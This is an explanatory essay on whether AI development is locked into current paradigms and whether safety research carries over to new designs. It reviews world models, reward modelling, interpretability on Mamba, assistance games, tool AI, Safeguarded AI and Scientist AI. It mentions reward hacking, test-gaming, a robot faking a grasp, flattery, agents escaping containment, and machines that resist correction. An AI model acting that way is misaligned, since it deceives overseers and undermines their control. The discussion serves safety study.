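LeCun's academic work shows what such a model looks like. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote at New York University, trained a small one on recordings of simulated robots and other moving objects. One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes this list and an action, and predicts the list for the next frame. Training minimises

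prediction error + λ × penalty

Without the penalty, the encoder could get a perfect score by turning every frame into the same list. The penalty pushes the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets its weight (0.1 in most of the experiments). To reach a goal, the system predicts where many sequences of actions would lead and picks the one that should end nearest to the goal. It carries out the first few actions, observes the result, and plans again.

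LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters (roughly, weights) and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained vision network, with competitive results. But the tasks were simple, such as pushing a block into place or moving between two rooms, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether world models could rival language models at general work. Such models can also fail when conditions differ from those in training. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by LeCun, addresses this by letting the model keep learning while it acts.

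LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor are both transformers. In September, World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Atlas, a world model that is also a transformer. The company's *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as an "autoregressive diffusion transformer" and reports that it improves with more training computation, as language models do. These projects reject next-word prediction, which is part of the training recipe, and aim at different products, but they keep the transformer and deep learning.

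Some text diffusion models also largely keep the network design of ordinary language models. An ordinary language model writes one word after another, while a diffusion model starts with masked text and fills in many words at once over several rounds. LLaDA, a 2025 example, uses almost the same network as Meta's Llama 3 but a different training objective.

Other founders are betting on reinforcement learning. David Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has also started a lab. He wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). If it worked,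 real-time learning would eliminate the separate training phase, a much deeper change to the recipe than any since 2017. Both companies are too new to judge by their results.

AMI's billion dollars is about a three-thousandth of what the five big technology companies have committed to future spending, but it is a large sum for an unproven idea. It qualifies the earlier suggestion that only charities and governments have a reason to fund alternatives. Investors will fund an alternative design if it might be more capable, but they are less likely to fund one whose only advantage is safety.

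### A prediction about rewards

Several years ago, a contributor to an online forum for alignment researchers suggested reinforcement learning as a possible case of lock-in in AI research. Researchers usually wrote the reward by hand, for instance by giving a program points for reaching a goal in a game, which is hard to do properly for complicated tasks. The contributor imagined researchers getting used to makeshift rewards, with software libraries and textbooks built around them, while methods that were probably safer stayed obscure. One of these was reward modelling, in which a second network learns from people's judgements what to reward. The contributor thought this lock-in would be weak, and that researchers would flock to reward modelling if DeepMind clearly showed it was better.

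Developers did adopt reward modelling, mainly because of language models. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so to train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank answers, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used its scores as the reward. By the end of 2022 the best-known AI product in the world used a learned reward, so the feared lock-in had not happened.

Developers then partly returned to hand-specified rewards. Reasoning models learn largely from problems in mathematics and programming, whose answers are easy to check automatically, though somebody has to write the checks. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, it left learned reward models out of the main reasoning stage, partly because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. Automatic checks have the same weakness as earlier hand-specified rewards, since a model can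 pass badly written tests without solving the problem. Developers now use both learned and hand-specified rewards, depending on the task.

Two changes in about three years suggest that developers are not locked into any one source of reward. Switching costs were low because developers could keep their networks and chips. But developers made both changes to improve capability, and the second moved away from a method that the forum contributor had considered safer. Low switching costs make it easier both to adopt a safer recipe and to abandon one.

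(The same forum post gave another example, the use of Python for machine learning instead of a language that catches more errors. That one has held up better.)

### How long will the present paradigms last?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander uses the dates of past paradigm shifts to estimate when the next one will come. Some people dismiss the dangers of AI because they think human-level AI needs a new paradigm, and Alexander replies that the new paradigm might arrive soon. The argument relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

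The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to be any point in the paradigm's lifetime. Suppose a paradigm is *a* years old. It will last more than *t* further years only if the present falls within the first a/(a + t) of its life, so

chance of lasting t more years = a / (a + t)

A paradigm that is a years old has a probability of a/(a + t) of lasting another t years, so the chance of a change reaches 25% after a/3 years and 50% after a years. Transformers are nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning is sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five years and a 50% chance within sixteen.

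The rule has done reasonably well so far, but there is very little to test it on. In 2020, when the transformer was three years old, the rule would have given it a 33% chance of lasting until 2026. In 2016, it would have given deep learning a 38% chance of lasting until then. Both lasted, which is not very surprising. In 2023, when training on human feedback was a year old, the rule would have given a 50% chance of something new within a year, and reasoning models appeared within that time.

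It is less clear that years are the right unit for Lindy's law. Suppose progress depends on the total amount of research done, and research on new architectures doubles every two years (an invented figure). Most of the research in the transformer's nine years would then be recent, and Lindy's law would give a 25% chance of a change within about ten months, not three years. Alexander also thinks growth in research could bring change sooner, and treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. The transformer's survival counts slightly against measuring by research. In 2022, that measure would have given it a 22% chance of lasting until now, compared with 56% if we measure by years. The forces that keep designs in place may also strengthen as companies invest more, which would make the wait longer than Lindy's law implies.

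A more serious problem is that Alexander estimates when something equally important will arrive, while the lock-in argument is about when developers will stop using something they already have. Most of the landmarks on Alexander's tree were additions. Reasoning models still go through pretraining and usually some training on human feedback, and companies that sell agents still sell chatbots. Only two of the changes since 2010 were clearly replacements: deep learning displaced older methods, and transformers displaced recurrent networks. Hybrids are now reversing part of the second replacement.

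With that caution, we can apply the formula to the earlier example, in which decisive systems arrive in five years on average. The last column of the table averages over the possible arrival dates.

| Level | Latest major change | Chance of another within 3 years | Chance of another before decisive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Deep learning, 2010 | 16% | 20% |
| Architecture | Transformer, 2017 | 25% | 30% |
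| Training recipe | Reasoning models, 2024 | 60% | 58% |
| Form of the product | Agents, 2025 | 75% | 70% |

The earlier example used a 43% chance that a closed window would reopen in time. That is too high for the two lower levels of technology and too low for the recipe and the product. The figures for architecture also depend on whether hybrids count as a new architecture. If they do, the last major change was in 2025 and the transformer belongs in the same row as agents.

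The lock-in argument is therefore strongest against designs that would replace deep learning, which has had no serious rival for over a decade. It is much weaker against new training stages, since developers have repeatedly added stages without giving up the old ones. For changes to architecture, its strength is in between. Developers have replaced most of a transformer's attention layers with layers that need less compute, but every major hybrid still runs on the same chips and learns by the same method. No developer has yet made such a swap for safety reasons.

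Alexander expects companies to avoid riskier changes as long as larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, companies would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had "lying around". A safer design would have to be one of those proposals and be developed enough for a company to test quickly.

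## Does safety research carry over when the paradigm changes?

Developers have changed their training recipe about every two years since 2020, so a researcher who studies the current recipe may publish just as developers stop using it. How much of the work stays useful depends on how closely it was tied to that recipe.

### Horses, cars and AI

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier warned of a "paradigmatic gap" between AI safety research and the AI it was supposed to make safe. Many researchers studied systems like those of the time and assumed their solutions would also apply to far more powerful ones, and Gauthier compared these researchers to city planners in the 1890s.

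New York then had more than a hundred thousand working horses. Manure piled up in the streets, the flies it attracted helped spread typhoid, and owners often abandoned dead horses where they fell. The growing city depended on its horses, so a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste. When trams and cars replaced the horses, the waste problem disappeared, and the work on manure had done nothing to prepare anyone for exhaust fumes.

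Gauthier concluded that researchers may be working on a problem that the next paradigm won't have, just as cars don't produce manure. Gauthier also concluded that a problem may persist while the researchers' solution stops working. Cars injure pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but Gauthier pointed out that airbags and traffic lights look nothing like the remedies of the horse era.

The traffic light is a safety measure that carried over to a new technology. London put up its first one, a gas-lit signal outside Parliament, in 1868 to control horse-drawn traffic. It exploded within a month, but the idea later worked for cars because vehicles can take turns whether horses or engines move them.

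Gauthier also listed assumptions of machine learning that might stop holding, and expected most to be obsolete within decades. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how well each has held up.

| Assumption in 2018 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Mostly true; products can store notes, but the weights rarely change in use |
| Systems learn by small adjustments that reduce error | True |
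| A model has a fixed set of adjustable weights | True, though many products also look things up |
| Agents learn by reinforcement learning, one time step after another | True, but usually after pretraining |
| Training examples are independent and come from an unchanging source | Roughly true of pretraining, less so of agents |
| An agent chooses from a fixed list of actions | Technically true, but a model can combine its fixed vocabulary into almost any instruction |
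| The designer specifies what each action does | False for agents that write and run code |
| A system works on separate, predefined tasks | False for general-purpose models, though much of their reinforcement learning still uses such tasks |
| Probabilistic inference is the framework for learning | Less central, though language models still predict probabilities |

Two of the nine have clearly fallen in eight years, and the fall of one made some safety research unusable. In 2018 Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh published a method for avoiding harmful side effects, in which an agent asks a person which features of its surroundings it may change. The designer first has to specify how every action affects every feature, which nobody could do for an agent with a web browser.

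But Gauthier also thought that the problem of specifying rewards for complicated tasks would matter only if several of these assumptions held, including that designers specify what actions do. That assumption no longer holds, and the problem has got worse, because an agent that can run any code has more ways to pass a test without doing the task.

### Christiano's case for starting anyway

Two years before Gauthier's warning, the researcher Paul Christiano defended alignment work on "prosaic" AI, which would match human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano gave such AI at least a 10% chance and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

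One reason was that the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on details such as the network's architecture. Christiano added that even if they did, there was a limit to how much researchers could gain by waiting to learn the details:

speed-up from knowing the design ≤ 1 / (probability of the likeliest design)

Suppose there are four possible designs, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and safety work on one is useless for the others. A team that works only on the most likely design has a 40% chance of doing something useful. Knowing the design in advance would raise that chance to 100%, making each hour of work worth 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as much. If work on the wrong design kept half its value, the team's work would keep an average of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 of its value, and knowing the design would make each hour worth only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as much.

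The bound assumes that researchers can already work on the most likely design, which Gauthier doubted. If there is a 70% chance that the next paradigm is something nobody has thought of, and the most likely known design has a 10% chance, knowing the next paradigm in advance could make work ten times as productive. That tenfold difference is about as large as the loss Toby Ord attributed to nearsightedness. The bound also applies only to the average result, and the team in the first example still has a 60% chance of achieving nothing.

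Christiano's other main reason was timing. Like Ord, he thought safety work matters more if AI comes early, and he guessed that an hour of it would be perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years. If the chance of that is 30%, the early scenario accounts for 3/(3 + 0.7), or 81%, of the expected value of an hour's work. Prosaic AI is also more likely in that scenario, since there is less time to invent something else.

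Rohin Shah, now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion in 2018. He accepted that a paradigm shift could well make his work useless for superintelligent AI, but he thought the work mattered if AI came soon, and he knew of no approach with much better odds.

The decade since has mostly supported Christiano, because deep learning is still the learning method. But he was wrong about how developers would train prosaic AI. He expected them to use mainly reinforcement learning, whereas early chatbots got most of their abilities from pretraining on human text.

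### Does safe AI need a deeper theory?

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thought that making prosaic AI safe was probably infeasible. They thought people would first have to understand intelligence much better than they do now.

One argument for studying general safety questions concerns AI that improves itself. Before switching to a more capable version, such a system would have to judge whether the new version would keep the same goals. If a mistake would be permanent, the system couldn't learn by trial and error and would need something close to a mathematical proof. MIRI therefore studied questions such as how a reasoner can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

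A theory that covers every possible reasoner would still apply after any paradigm shift, but it might not help much with a particular machine. Much of this theory assumes that powerful AI would explicitly maximise a mathematical measure of value, which Shah doubted. He expected a bad modification to make a system less competent rather than turn it against people. If so, developers could test each change after making it.

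Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible approach. He also thought that strong evidence of impossibility would be extremely valuable, because without it AI researchers probably wouldn't seriously move to a different way of building AI. If he is right, failed attempts to make today's systems safe could do more to get an alternative design adopted than further work on that design.

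### From simulated robots to chatbots

Reward modelling, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, shows how far a safety method can carry over. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a score. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. The reward model learned to assign each clip a total reward R so that

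chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

For example, if A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

OpenAI later used the same method for language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. One result was InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers had to make additions, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, but the core of the method, which only needs outputs that people can compare, survived changes of architecture, training recipe and product.

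The main weakness of training on human judgements, that a system can learn to win approval without doing the task well, also carried over to language models. One simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. Language models can learn to flatter users or to sound right when they are wrong.

This is a famous success, so it can't show how often safety methods carry over. Even a method that does carry over needs work on each new model. Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a developer has to produce one set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change meant to improve safety affects how well the model meets the others in ways nobody anticipated.

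### From image networks to recurrent ones

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, has produced more direct tests. One of its simplest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). Researchers first trained probes on image-recognition networks and later used them to predict whether a language model was processing a true statement, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Some of the later probes failed on simple negations, which suggests they had learned something that only correlates with truth.

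In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability techniques developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent designs. In one experiment, they trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested whether the probes could find the right answers to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt.

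The probes worked at least as well on Mamba as on a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. One common type of probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, and another scored 0.78 and 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Results were slightly worse on Mamba for a detector meant to flag when a model had switched to answering as Bob.

Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to change behaviour, had moderate effects on both models. It changed the probability of the targeted behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and barely affected flattery in either. Paulo and colleagues didn't test methods that trace a computation step by step.

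Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a small Mamba model with Pythia, a small transformer, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many "features". For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar words. The average correlation between matched features was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different random starting points, so changing the architecture made little difference beyond the effect of retraining.

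But the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word. Complex features typically matched less well, and the features that matter for safety, such as one for deception, are probably complex.

Wang and colleagues then traced how each model continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a model should predict "B" when "A" appears again. Transformers do this with two attention heads. Mamba, which has no attention heads, combines "A" and "B" in a local filter, then writes the result to memory one word late. The two methods are similar, but a researcher could not find Mamba's by looking for attention heads.

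Later studies give mixed results. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a transformer's. This is weak evidence, because they had no baseline and set the threshold at 0.35 after seeing that the best matches had overlaps of 0.23 to 0.41 (1 would be identical). *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 between the activations of Mamba and a transformer, but a functional similarity of only 0.23. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a detector of harmful requests built on a transformer also worked on a Mamba-type model once they had aligned the two models' activations, although the best place to read the signal depends on the architecture.

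Safety research seems to carry over more easily when the change is in the training recipe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four families of models. Probes trained on a base model stayed about as accurate on a reasoning model and a chat model derived from it. But the threshold for raising an alarm did not carry over from one set of prompts to another, and on an independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

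Some changes within the transformer cause as much trouble for interpretability methods as replacing it. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each word to a few of many small subnetworks. To find out what an activation does, researchers often replace it and see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a mixture of experts, the replacement may also change which experts the later layers use, so it is hard to tell what caused the change in output. The survey also says that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. A method that works on every architecture could therefore still fail to reduce risk.

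### Good behaviour may not carry over

All these networks learned from human text. Steven Byrnes expects a new paradigm that won't learn from it, and his *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that most of the reassuring evidence about today's models will then be irrelevant.

Pretraining teaches a model to write what a person would write, and Byrnes thinks this is why developers can get helpful and honest behaviour from the model so easily. In a partly made-up example, a model's chance of correctly answering a hard mathematical problem rises from 10^−50 before training to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

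The "brain-like" AI that Byrnes expects would get its goals entirely from rewards, without imitating anyone. It might be kind only when kindness benefited it. Byrnes also expects AI to go back to doing exactly what its reward specifies instead of what the designer meant, a problem that many researchers now dismiss. An older program, for example, paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. If Byrnes is right, some research from the 2010s will be more useful than much of what replaced it.

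This argument depends on a paradigm that nobody has built, but part of it already applies to language models. As developers do more reinforcement learning, human text influences the models less, so the good behavior of earlier chatbots becomes weaker evidence of how their successors will behave.

### Which kinds of research carry over

A method carries over to systems that share the features it relies on. On the evolutionary tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a probe should work on almost any branch that descends from early neural networks, while a study of attention heads applies only to descendants of the transformer. The ratings below are rough judgements.

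| Research | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls and logging | Well | They work on any computer program |
| Learning from human comparisons | Well | It needs only outputs that people can judge |
| General theory of intelligent agents | Well in principle | It doesn't depend on how developers build the agent, but its assumptions may not fit |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Partly | Researchers can reuse the tests but must run them again |
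| Probes and steering | Partly | Other networks have activations too, but researchers must find where to read them and recalibrate |
| Maps of particular circuits | Badly | Another architecture may do the same job with different parts |
| Evidence that a model behaves well | Badly | Behaviour depends on how developers trained that model |

Safety methods that read a model's written reasoning depend on a design choice that developers could abandon.

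Even partial transfer considerably weakens the mirror-image worry that safety work on current designs will become outdated. In the earlier example, a four-year monitoring project fell in value from 2.0 to 0.5 because developers would probably have changed their recipe before it finished. If the method kept half its value on the new recipe, the project would be worth about 1.3.

### What the dominant design has absorbed

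Ideas can also move from alternative designs into the dominant one, as reward modelling did. Attempts to build networks that are easier to interpret have had less success. In 2022 Anthropic researchers changed one mathematical function inside a transformer, which made more of its units interpretable with little loss of performance. But the change may also have hidden other features, so the gain in understanding was uncertain. OpenAI researchers later trained transformers in which nearly all the connection weights were zero. The remaining connections formed circuits simple enough to follow, but these networks need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability. Barez and colleagues note that deployed systems still use conventional networks with no built-in interpretability.

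Developers have also taken ideas from older, rule-based AI. Agents now hand calculations and proofs to conventional programs whose steps people can check. As with reward modelling, developers could add these programs to their existing networks, and customers got a better product.

These cases are too few to show whether the 30% chance of a reusable part in the earlier example is realistic. But a design might be useful even if developers adopt none of it. The OpenAI researchers have begun linking their sparse networks to ordinary ones, so that people could use the readable network to understand the one that companies sell.

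## What has happened to research on safer designs?

Most proposals for a safer kind of AI never get beyond a paper. Five have lasted long enough to have a track record: assistance games, tool AI, the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, LawZero's Scientist AI, and MIRI's search for a replacement for deep learning. None has become the usual way to build advanced AI. Whether lock-in explains this depends on which part of the value formula was weak: the chance of success (s), an open window (o), adoption (a) or the gain (G).

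### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell distinguished "making AI safe" from "making safe AI". He wants machines that are safe because of how they work, not because people restrain them afterwards. He thinks the usual approach goes wrong at the start, when designers give a machine a fixed objective. If that objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing it.

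Russell's alternative, set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine isn't given those preferences and has to learn about them from what people do. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues had already expressed the idea mathematically in 2016. In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what determines it.

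In an example from Russell's book, a robot could book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as the robot can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Booking straight away is worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also tell Harriet its plan and let her switch it off if she dislikes it. There is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, which is then worth 30 on average, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either of the other options.

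More generally, if U is the unknown value of a plan and the person judges it correctly,

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The difference between the two sides is the value of information, as it was for the landowner who waited to learn what wild land was worth. Here the information comes from Harriet's decision.

A robot that is certain that U is positive gains nothing by asking. The value of asking also depends on how often Harriet makes the wrong decision. If she does so with probability p, asking is worth 18 − 26p, so the robot should book at once if she is wrong more than 31% of the time. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences may have no reason to accept correction.

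The practical obstacle was computation. The machine has to plan while considering everything the person might want, so for years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In 2025 a Berkeley group that included Russell published AssistanceZero, an assistant for the building game Minecraft. It combines a neural network with the kind of search that AlphaZero used, and it handles more than 10^400 possible building goals. People who used it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings. It is still far from a general assistant, but it shows that assistance games can run on deep learning, so adopting them would change the training recipe but not the learning method.

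Language model developers already use part of the idea in reward modelling. But they usually train the model to score well on the learned reward as if it were correct, which discards the uncertainty that gave Harriet's robot a reason to ask. The full gain (G) would require the rest of the idea. The main obstacle to the rest was s, since the researchers needed nine years to get from the theory to Minecraft.

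### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a more ambitious version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to grow as a collection of services. One might translate, another might design chips, and others would develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including improving AI. But each service would have a bounded task and limited resources, and none would need long-term goals. Drexler accepted that people would build some agents, but argued that they didn't need a single general agent to get the benefits of superintelligence.

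Gwern had argued in 2016 that tools would tend to become agents anyway. First, agents are faster. If a programming job has 30 steps and an AI takes one minute over each, an agent working alone finishes in half an hour. If a person spends ten minutes checking every step, the job takes five and a half hours. Second, agents can learn more, because they can choose to look up the facts, run the calculations and try the experiments that will improve their results most.

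The market has mostly moved from tools toward agents, as Gwern argued it would. ChatGPT was close to a tool at first, because it could only write text. Within four months of its release, OpenAI had announced plugins that let it browse the web and run code, and an independent developer had released Auto-GPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks with many actions.

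Drexler was right about some of the structure. Companies sell bounded services such as transcription and code review, and agents often hand parts of a job to other agents or to ordinary software. But all of these usually rely mostly on the same general model. A bounded task therefore no longer implies a system with bounded abilities, and much of the safety in Drexler's picture depended on those abilities being bounded.

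Lock-in explains very little of this, because the form of the product is the easiest of the four levels to change. Any developer could stop selling agents, but it would lose customers to those that didn't. The weak term is *a*, and it was already weak when designs were still easy to change.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the government, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed the programme, and in 2024 he described the general approach in a paper with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others. The approach needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions) and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. A proof checker then confirms that what the AI produces will meet the specification,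 provided the world model is right.

ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a secure facility in which frontier AI would stay contained while producing narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would release only the applications whose guarantees passed a check.

Nobody could check how a neural network controlling a power grid would behave in every possible state, but an AI could look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls while the grid is away from its stable state, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction until it hangs still. Such a function is hard to find but far easier to check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, explains how AI can do the searching while a small, trusted program does the checking. People would not have to trust the AI that found the function, and developers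 could keep using transformers.

The 2025 call offered £18 million to a single UK nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, and applicants had to find another £3.6 million elsewhere. ARIA cancelled the competition around the time applications were due to close. In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ARIA would probably have picked none of the applicants, because many of the capabilities the funded team was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default". ARIA moved the money to the programme's mathematical tools.

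Ammann, who now directs the programme, repeats this explanation and adds another. Safeguarded AI had also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

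These reasons affect different terms. The arrival of capabilities by default lowers s, which should count only what would not otherwise have existed in time. Suppose the £18 million team had a 30% chance of succeeding, but there was an 80% chance that companies would do the same work soon enough anyway. Then s would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The failure to get agreement lowers a, because fewer governments would require the gatekeeper.

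Neither is lock-in in the strict sense. Dalrymple and Ammann don't say that developers had invested too much in another design to switch, and a developer could put a gatekeeper around its present models. Although Ammann doesn't claim this, one could argue that rapid progress with those models also made governments less willing to restrict them, which would be a looser, political kind of lock-in.

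Progress in the dominant design even helped what remained of the programme, because better models find proofs faster. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. After each cycle, a separate team attacks the result. As a first project, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

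He also expects AI companies to train their models with the tools, which ARIA will release as open source. A proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker is much harder to fool than an ordinary test. The specification can still be wrong, so, as Ammann acknowledges, people have to examine the specifications and assumptions especially carefully. The programme set out to change how the world deploys advanced AI, but its most important result may be a component that companies add to the AI they already build.

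### How Scientist AI separates claims from facts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argues that recent incidents, in which agents escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, stem from both stages of the usual training, because models pick up some goals from the people they imitate and others from the rewards. Scientist AI would be a predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true.

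The training data would be largely the same text that other developers use, in a different format. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning almost everything people have written into records that someone made a claim, with the source and date. A web page that calls the Earth flat would become a true record that somebody made that claim. The paper reserves a second format, which states facts directly, for things like measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs.

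An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a remedy has a 10% chance of working. If it works, 90% of the websites that discuss it will say it works, and if it doesn't, 60% still will. A model that imitated these websites would recommend the remedy 63% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6). But somebody who reads one favourable website should conclude that the remedy has only a 14% chance of working (0.09/0.63). Scientist AI should be able to give either number, depending on whether the question is about the websites or the remedy.

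Most interesting questions have no verified answers to learn from, so the training procedure makes the system explain each claim it reads. A part called the Explainer proposes possible explanations, and the predictor assigns each a probability. One explanation must always be that the claim is true. If a website claims that a remedy works, other explanations might be that the author is selling it or copied another site. Training favours probabilities that are consistent with one another and together account for all the data. If a thousand websites make the same claim because they copied one source, their agreement doesn't make the remedy any more likely to work.

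Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected that today's models mostly reject conspiracy theories and probably already represent the truth internally. Bengio agreed about the internal representation, but he thinks people lack a reliable way to ask for it, since an ordinary model answers a question as some character would. Scientist AI would learn the factual format from mathematics and programs, and people would then use that format to ask about politics or psychology. Bengio and colleagues assume that the format would carry over to subjects with so few verified facts, and they say experiments should test this assumption.

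### Training that ignores consequences

The second part of the design is what Bengio calls consequence invariance. Developers may adjust the predictor only according to how well it explains a fixed set of past data. They may not reward it for any effect of its answers, even a good one.

This rules out even rewards for accurate forecasts, because a forecast can affect what happens. Suppose many people trust an AI's election forecasts and vote for whichever candidate it names. If its developers rewarded it for correct forecasts, it could learn to name the candidate most likely to win once named. Scientist AI would instead estimate what would happen if each possible forecast were published. Separate software, which people can inspect, would decide what to publish.

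The rule also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the predictor by how well they perform after release. Developers can add observations made after release to the data for a later model, but only as ordinary evidence. Companies might find this ban hard to follow, because they usually keep the versions that customers like, and customers sometimes like versions that flatter them.

A predictor without goals could still help someone build an agent. A user could ask how likely each of many possible actions is to achieve some aim, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. Critics once saw this as a flaw, but Bengio now plans to build agents in roughly this way. The same network would estimate the probability that each action causes harm, and a guardrail would reject the dangerous ones.

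### The safety argument

LawZero's formal argument, published in July 2026, addresses only the danger that training accidentally produces a predictor that steers people towards serious harm. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. The guardrail blocks answers whose predicted risk is too high, so a predictor could cause such a harm only by repeatedly underestimating the risk in a coordinated way.

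They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well they satisfy the training objective, and prove that at every point in training

chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

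The argument depends on whether R and C are small, which is harder to establish than the proof. R would be 10^−40 if a harmful plan needed 40 separate underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, and the errors were independent. But a single quirk in a network's weights might produce all 40.

C is harder to judge. Training can find extremely rare networks when it rewards whatever makes them unusual, which is how language models learn to write. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in their procedure rewards danger. This is plausible, but dangerous predictors might share some feature that training does reward. The theorem assumes this effect is limited, and nobody has measured C or R for a large network.

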